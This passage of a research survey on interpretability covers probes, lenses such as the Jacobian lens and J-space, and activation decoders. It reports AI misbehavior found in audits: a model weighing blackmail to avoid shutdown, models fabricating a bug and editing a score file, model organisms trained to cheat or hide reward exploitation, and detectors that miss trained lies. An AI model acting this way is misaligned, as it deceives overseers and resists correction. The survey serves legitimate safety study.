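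A study that reported only the 86 percent could easily have called it a decision. The same caution applies to the arithmetic probes, which became accurate around when the model was about to write the value, although the activation swaps there give separate evidence that the model used the information. *Why2Speak* (2026) found an equally late rise in probe accuracy in a model that could act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision about as well as a classifier that saw only the text (AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.631). At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC reached 0.976, but by then the activations may simply contain information copied from what the model has just written.

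The words a model is about to write can't explain every early probe reading, however. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far, the probe predicted the final answer much better than the next candidate mentioned. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. At least for multiple-choice questions, the evidence suggests that probes can predict the final answer itself. For tool calls, the steering results also show that the model uses something along the probed direction. In both cases, further reasoning might still change the model's choice.

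### Whether a finished solution is right

Once the reasoning is complete, a different question is whether its conclusion is correct. Clue, a verifier that Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, introduced, needs no training beyond taking averages. It records the activation at every layer at the start and end of the reasoning, and subtracts the first from the second:

Δ(ℓ) = h_end(ℓ) − h_start(ℓ)

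The subtraction is meant to remove what the prompt contributed. Clue averages Δ over 10,000 correct solutions to older mathematics problems and separately over 10,000 incorrect solutions to such problems. For a new solution, it computes the distance between Δ and each average at every layer, takes the mean distance across layers, and predicts the label of the nearer average.

Clue correctly judged 80.9 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a weak judge by current standards, correctly judged 58.6 percent when it saw only the part after the reasoning. On a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions, the two nearly tied, with 81.1 percent for Clue and 80.1 percent for GPT-4o, but Clue recognized only 51 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4o. On the 2025 competition, Clue recognized 70 percent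 of the wrong solutions and GPT-4o recognized 34 percent.

Clue can also choose among many solutions to a problem. In the version published as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote among 64 solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.7 percent of the 2024 problems. A vote among the 16 solutions that Clue ranked highest solved 70.0 percent, a gain of four problems out of the competition's 30.

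Even this crude rule works, which is good evidence that the activations contain information related to correctness. But correct solutions may also differ from incorrect ones in length, or in how often the model changed course, and the comparison with GPT-4o can't rule out that the averages reflect these differences instead. Their ability to predict success therefore doesn't show that the model represents its solution as correct.

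### Lies, errors and role-play

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) describes a probe for lies that later studies often compare with their own detectors. Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe learns to identify which instruction was given, using the activations at the last five remaining tokens. In use, it averages its scores over the whole reply and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary, harmless replies exceed.

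The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After correcting this, they found that the probe caught 73.2 percent on the role-playing test. The correction did not change how the probe ranked replies.

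This probe did worse in later tests. It did little better than guessing in many settings of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on a part of the collection where a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. Other parts cover models that give wrong answers to users who announce harmful plans, and models that contradict their established description of themselves.

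A low score on such a test could mean that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to find. Smith and colleagues raised this labeling difficulty, and their examples apply to these settings. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, so the false statement may have been sincere under the first instruction. In another case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a user with harmful plans, but this was hardly an attempt to deceive, since the model immediately explained that it had done so deliberately.

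Role-play is ambiguous in a different way. In one common test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and then deceives its manager when questioned. But the manager is a character in a story, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Given a similar scenario about a secret agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions between its lines of dialogue. When the researchers asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher.

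Ordinary errors in the answer key add to the problem, as some replies labeled as lies may be correct. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the Liars' Bench replies to users with harmful plans. Its judgments differed from the answer key for 34 percent of the replies labeled as lies, compared with 13 percent of those labeled honest.

One reply to these objections is to look only for statements the model believes to be false, as Liars' Bench does, rather than for an intention to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes. Another reply is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where current models often state their plans. Smith and colleagues accept this for now, but object that it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it, and that a probe tested this way may only detect explicit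 talk of deceiving. A third reply is that a detector trained on simple lies may generalize to serious ones, but nobody can confirm this without examples of serious lies.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide something that they mention freely in their reasoning. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French. If she asks, it reasons that it knows her gender and then denies knowing it. The researchers kept only replies in which the reasoning stated the belief. They also tested two of the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks, where the models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 to 78 percent of cases and those trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94 percent.

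They then compared three detectors on these models and on the same base models when prompted to lie about trivia. The detectors were Apollo's probe, a probe that reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", and a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

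| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so the activations still held some information about them, but the threshold set from ordinary replies was nearly useless. The probe also failed when a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender, which suggests that it doesn't detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version and did worse only on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the lie.

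On prompted lies across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, so size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes. They think probes are more promising as one of several ways to find suspicious behavior, where a probe can be useful even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying.

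Deception probes seem to detect information that separates honest from deceptive replies in particular settings, and selecting transferable directions, as described earlier, may make them work in more settings. A general lie detector would work only if lies had something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. If some lies arise in a similar way, better labels alone won't enable a probe to detect them.

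## Reading a layer as a ranked list of words

A lens maps an activation onto the model's own vocabulary and returns the words that match best. Unlike a probe, it needs no labeled examples, which are scarce for lies and don't exist for concepts that nobody thought to look for. A lens can therefore reveal a concept that the researcher did not expect.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, to an activation h from a middle layer instead of the final one:

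logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before the unembedding. The logit lens skips all the layers after h. This does little harm near the end of the network, because few additions to the residual stream remain. In earlier layers, most of the additions are still missing, and a layer may also store a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding uses, so the logit lens often returns a list of unrelated word fragments.

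Belrose and colleagues tried to correct this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, measures the gap. It is 0 when q matches p exactly, and 0.37 when the model gives "red" 90 percent and "blue" 10 percent but the lens gives each 50 percent.

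A lens trained this way learns to predict the model's answer, even at layers where the model is still computing an earlier step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to identify the planet Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the layers, while the paper's own lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the offset b, which is the same for every activation. Its readings there therefore contain very little information about the activation.

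### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, start from cause and effect. Suppose one nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small vector δ. The later layers carry the nudge forward, and the final residual stream at position t′ changes by approximately

Δh(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The term in square brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final vector changes as number j of the activation changes. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the approximate change in every word's score. When t′ = t, the Jacobian is the identity matrix (because the nudge itself stays in the stream) plus whatever the later layers add in response. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix.

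A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with the use the model makes of it in that prompt. Take an activation that represents France. In a question about capitals, strengthening it makes "Paris" more likely. In most other contexts it does nothing for "Paris", but makes "France" slightly more likely at some later point. Suppose it raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten prompts, and the score of "Paris" by 4 in one prompt and 0 in the others. In the prompt about capitals, "Paris" wins by 4 to 1. On average, "France" wins by 1 to 0.4. The Jacobian lens therefore uses an average:

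J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data, though ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses. Computing the matrices takes many backward passes, but only has to be done once per model.

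A toy example without the normalization shows what the matrix J does. The unembedding contains just two words, with vectors Paris = (1, 0) and France = (0, 1), and the activation is h = (0, 2). The logit lens gives Paris a score of 0 and France a score of 2, so it ranks France first. If J swaps the two coordinates, then Jh = (2, 0), and the Jacobian lens ranks Paris first, with a probability of 88 percent. The rankings differ because this layer stores "Paris" on the axis that the last layer uses for "France", and J translates between the two. The Jacobian lens result doesn't mean that the model has worked out the capital of France.

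*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda explains why derivatives work better here than the tuned lens's fitting. Fitting finds whatever tends to follow when the model represents basketball, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed. A derivative measures the effect of strengthening that representation by an infinitesimal amount, which is too small a change to trigger the later computation. He also attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later positions. For example, after the name "Michael Jordan", a model may have retrieved "basketball" even though the word is unlikely to come next.

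Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets and large in the other four, which included planned rhymes and arithmetic. The tuned lens recovered almost none of them in two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and it was the worst of the three at doing so through most of the network.

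### The J-space

A word's lens vector at layer ℓ is its row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ). In the toy case, the lens vectors are (0, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for France. A real vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so one can build any activation from enough lens vectors. Saying that an activation consists of certain words is therefore informative only if a few words suffice.

The J-space is therefore the set of vectors that one can write as

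c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where the v's are any k lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. With k = 1, the J-space of the toy model consists of two rays, (c, 0) and (0, c). The activation (0.5, 2) lies on neither. The nearest point is (0, 2) on the Paris ray, so (0, 2) is its J-space component and (0.5, 0) is the remainder.

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but they probably represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. Together they account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens's top 25 across all the layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the top 25 at some layer once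 the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read, so the vectors seem to represent the category together.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues based their tests of the J-space on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. In this theory, many specialized brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. A person can then put it into words, deliberately hold it in mind, reason with it and apply it to new tasks, while routine processing continues without it. They tested whether the J-space has each of these properties.

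For report, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it. Just before the model named a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. The researchers then exchanged two concepts in the activation:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", c holds the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. Everything else in the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

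The lens is built to find directions that affect the output, so this result is nearly guaranteed. In a second, more demanding experiment, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, from the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. They split each vector into a J-space component, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. At equal strength, swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainders and 88 percent for the lens vectors. When the researchers also kept the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, the remainders' success rate fell from 5 percent to zero. So most of what the model represents about a concept has little direct effect on whether the model can name it.

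One test of deliberate control had the model copy a sentence about a crooked painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. "Orange" ranked first in the lens over a range of layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". These words almost never appeared without an instruction. But mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept had hardly any effect compared with mentioning it alone, though calling it irrelevant to the task reduced its presence there. The evidence for deliberate control is therefore weaker than the painting example suggests, and the strongest evidence is that the model can keep a mentioned concept out of the J-space.

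The instructions acted specifically on the J-space. Telling the model to imagine that the JavaScript code it was reading was Python raised "python" in the lens's ranking. A probe for the programming language, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved, though real Python code moved such probes by several standard deviations. The instruction made the model represent the label "python" but not the code itself as Python.

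The most persuasive results involve reasoning that the model does not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

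One alternative explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. Nanda considers a related possibility, that a model answering a question about France's capital adds a general "Frenchness" to a "capital city" direction without first arriving at France. If either were true, swapping the hidden step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model computes the hidden step first.

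Arithmetic offers a stricter check. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in that order. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favor 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because the same inserted number led to different answers, it was not merely pushing the model towards a particular output. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

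The lens also revealed planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" before the model wrote the second line led it to write "the morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

### Reuse and selectivity

If many processes read the same representation, replacing it should change the answers to many kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps worked for 42 of 48 questions about countries and none of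 the 48 about numbers, so this reuse is well established for countries but much less so in general. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. The lens vectors for small numbers may not match the model's own representation of them, or the model may handle them outside the J-space.

In another test, the model read eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and did several tasks that depended on the passage's language. The researchers swapped the name of each language for another in the model's internal state. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language and translated "hello" as "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally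 often in all of these tasks, so its appearance alone didn't show whether the model was using it.

Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the line was. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the text.

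To suppress the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They left a vector in place if its word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from saying what it was about to say. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

| Result of the strongest suppression | Tasks |
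|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Accuracy near zero | Two-step questions |
| Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 | Analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summaries, trivia questions, translation, sonnets |

Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Writing the steps down presumably replaces some of what the J-space would otherwise hold.

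Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this experiment as deleting the J-space entirely and says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". That overstates the results. The procedure removed only the most active vectors, and the model did worse on trivia questions, although many require just one fact. Most of the tasks it could still do supply the possible answers, while those it did worse on require it to produce one. Removing directions defined by their effect on future words might mainly damage the model's ability to produce answers, however much reasoning a task involves. The two-step questions and the language swaps are better evidence for the division between flexible and automatic processing, because each test targets a known piece of information.

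### Hidden concepts in safety audits

The readings "fake" and "fictional" mentioned earlier came from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. It learned that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the assistant down that day. The word "leverage" appeared in the lens as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read the shutdown notice.

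Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized the scenario as staged. They removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens related to testing and artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs, or 7 percent.

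In most of the remaining runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so evaluation awareness only partly explains its restraint. The main comparison was with an unaltered model. A run with 28 unrelated words removed would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model at all. The near disappearance of comments about being tested suggests that the removal worked as intended. A perfect score on such a test can therefore overstate how well the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

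Other audits of Anthropic's models produced readings like these:

- Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud", while the model's reply ignored the results without explanation.
- Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the turning point, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything suggesting deception.
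- Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance, but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

In these three cases, the researchers read the lens alongside transcripts that already showed what had gone wrong. The lens might be most useful when the text looks normal, so they also tried it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, but almost never in a comparison model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practiced cheating itself, so they could reflect what it had learned about cheating as well as an intention to cheat. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens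 revealed nothing.

Another organism had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model's list, and the logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

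The lens can also yield a numerical score. Gurnee and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with a method that describes activations in full sentences, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. It also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. But four of sixteen evaluations scored no higher than real programming sessions, so the score doesn't reliably distinguish tests from normal use.

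A single word is easy to overinterpret. When the model copied a sentence after being told not to think about a concept, "damn" appeared in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent in the same model before post-training (the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The word never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Anthropic suggests that the model seems to notice its own lapse. The paper is more cautious, because the instruction alone might bring up "damn" even if the model doesn't register a failure.

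### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when it isn't asked to. Gurnee and colleagues based a training method on this prediction. They had Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

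To create the answers, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task. They left the principles out of the training examples. Training rewarded only the words of the reflection, so the model was never trained on demonstrations of better behavior on the task itself. They never asked it to reflect in the later tests.

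In the first test, the model had to summarize the work of a programming agent that had fabricated a bug. The summaries were scored for dishonesty from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

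After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model began its reply. On the first test, removing 176 such words brought the trained model's dishonesty score back up to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on these concepts. On the second test, removing 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. So some of that effect was unrelated to the training, and much of the improvement remained.

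### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that are a single token long. "Blackmail" showed up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A variant called the template lens covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the activations just before the word and found the direction that best separates them from the activations before other words. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" using this lens changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but replacing only the first fragments of the names did not. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

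A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Threat", "executive" and "shutdown" could describe a threat by or against the executive. Some readings make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts without a one-token name or from meaningful content that people fail to recognize.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words yet, or the lens may be unable to read them. One experiment supports the first explanation without relying on the lens. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, where readable words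 begin, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The model's processing therefore changes at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold content that the lens misses.

The linear approximation limits the lens's accuracy at every layer. J is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a very small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. Attention and the MLPs are nonlinear, so the later layers don't respond in proportion to large changes. J is also averaged over ordinary text and may fit an unusual context badly. Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an imprecise vector leaves part of the concept in place, and adding one inserts the error along with the concept.

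The lens's selectivity may be its most serious limit for safety. If a model can break lines at the right width without the count appearing in the lens, sufficiently practiced misbehavior might not appear either. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a harmful plan.

### The workspace comparison and a replication

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the workspace theory, which holds that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could be conscious. They require a conscious system to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They find clear evidence of the first ability in the J-space and preliminary signs of the second.

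Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. Brain activity sustains itself through loops, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token and can return to the first layer only through the written text. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Later analyses, including the one with blended countries, partly answered this objection. They still doubt that the J-space's capacity limits resemble those in humans.

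Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. Different ones might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. The lens would still group them together, because it selects for any direction that makes a word more likely. For the same reason, the unusually wide effects of lens vectors inside the model are weaker evidence of a shared workspace than they seem. This strong objection doesn't challenge the swap experiments, but it means that the J-space could be a useful catalog of separate representations rather than a shared workspace.

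The theory in its usual form also requires specialized modules that all receive the same information, which the paper doesn't show. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internals of language models. They remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences, because information can be available for reasoning and report without being experienced.

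Nanda takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain, and says the paper did not much change his views on consciousness. He finds overwhelming evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but isn't convinced that it has every property the paper attributes to it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, but also expects it to produce many false positives and miss some important things.

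His judgment draws on a replication of the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, which makes it unlikely that the findings depend on something peculiar to Claude. The replication differed in one detail. On some of the prompts that Nanda examined, swapping the hidden step and swapping the final answer were about equally effective, as they would be if the model added "Frenchness" to "capital city" without working out France first. The order of steps that the lens suggests may therefore hold for only some questions. Anthropic has released code for the method and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can check this prompt by prompt.

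## Decoders that answer questions about an activation

A text decoder is a language model that describes an activation in sentences or answers questions about it, so it can express how concepts relate, which a lens's list of words leaves out. Most text decoders work the same way. Software copies an activation from the target model, then inserts it at the position of a placeholder token while the decoder processes a second prompt. The decoder continues the text as usual, and attention carries information from the inserted vector to the words that follow, as it would from an ordinary token.

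### Decoders without special training

The simplest decoder is an unchanged copy of the target model. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They put five placeholders where the user's message would be, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, they replaced the vector at each placeholder with the activation they wanted to decode. Because the model can already summarize messages, it continued the reply with a summary of the activation.

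To test the summaries, Chen and colleagues used passages from text-based games that describe a series of actions. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and had the model choose between two of its possible states. It chose correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the method a general form:

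h(decoder, layer ℓ\*, position i\*) ← f(h(target model, layer ℓ, position i))

The function f can leave the activation unchanged or translate it for a decoder of a different size. The logit lens is the special case where f changes nothing and ℓ\* is the last layer, so only the unembedding remains.

Patchscopes can read early layers, where lenses return mostly noise. In one example, the activation came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and the second prompt was a list of names with short descriptions. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the decoder wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits only the word "Wales". With layer 5 it described the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. The last token's activation apparently reflected more of the name in later layers.

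The second prompt can also ask for a particular fact, such as a country's currency. Patchscopes clearly beat linear probes on six of twelve such tasks with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It correctly named a company's chief executive 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. But the comparison favored Patchscopes, which was marked correct if inserting the activation at any layer of the decoder produced the right answer within 20 tokens, while the probe got a single guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

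A decoder can answer correctly even when the activation doesn't contain the answer. If an activation represents France and the prompt asks for the capital, the decoder can supply "Paris" from its own training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so they claim only that the decoder can derive the answer from the activation without seeing the original text.

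Untrained decoders also often produce nonsense. A decoder's early layers normally receive vectors close to token embeddings. An activation from the middle of the network can have a much larger norm and can store the same concept along a different direction, and the early layers never received such vectors during training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works at all because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which keeps representations partly compatible across layers. When they aren't compatible enough, the decoder still writes fluent text, but it may be unrelated to the activation.

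### Training on planted attributes

The obvious remedy is to train the decoder on activations, but this requires pairing them with correct statements about them, which nobody can write by inspecting the numbers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead gave the target model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. Because they knew the instruction, they knew what information the activations should contain. A commercial language model wrote the control prompts and matching questions and answers, 16,732 items in all.

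The decoder started as a copy of the target model. Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15, inserted them at the decoder's first layer and trained the decoder to minimize

L = −log p(answer | activations, question)

In some examples, the decoder received the control prompt's activations. In others, the researchers masked these and supplied only the activations of the user's message, or of the message and the reply. A message such as "What is 2 + 2?" does not mention pirates, so the decoder can detect the instruction only from information that attention has moved into the message's activations.

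The correct answers still come from someone reading the control prompt. A decoder could therefore get a perfect score by text inversion, which means reconstructing the instruction from the activations and then answering like any other reader. The training does nothing to discourage this. It also provides no way to distinguish a target model that is acting on the instruction from one that merely represents it.

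The same penalty L can steer the target model. One picks a question and a desired answer, for instance "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Cheerful", and computes how L changes with each number in the activation. A small step in the direction that lowers L is

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

where η sets the size of the step. One can also carry the gradient further back and adjust the weights that produced h. Pan and colleagues used such gradients to reduce stereotyped output and to control the sentiment of generated text. The attraction is that a sentence is enough to specify the change, with no set of contrasting examples. But the gradient directly optimizes the decoder's answer, and a change that satisfies the decoder need not have the same effect on the target model, so the model's own output has to confirm it.

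### Activation oracles

Barez and colleagues accept that this training addresses the unfamiliar-vector problem, but question how far the learned skill generalizes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Activation Oracles* by training decoders on more varied data and testing them on tasks unlike those in training. An activation oracle is meant to answer any question about any activation from its target model. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the work, describes the aim as probes on demand, where a researcher writes down the property to look for instead of training a new classifier.

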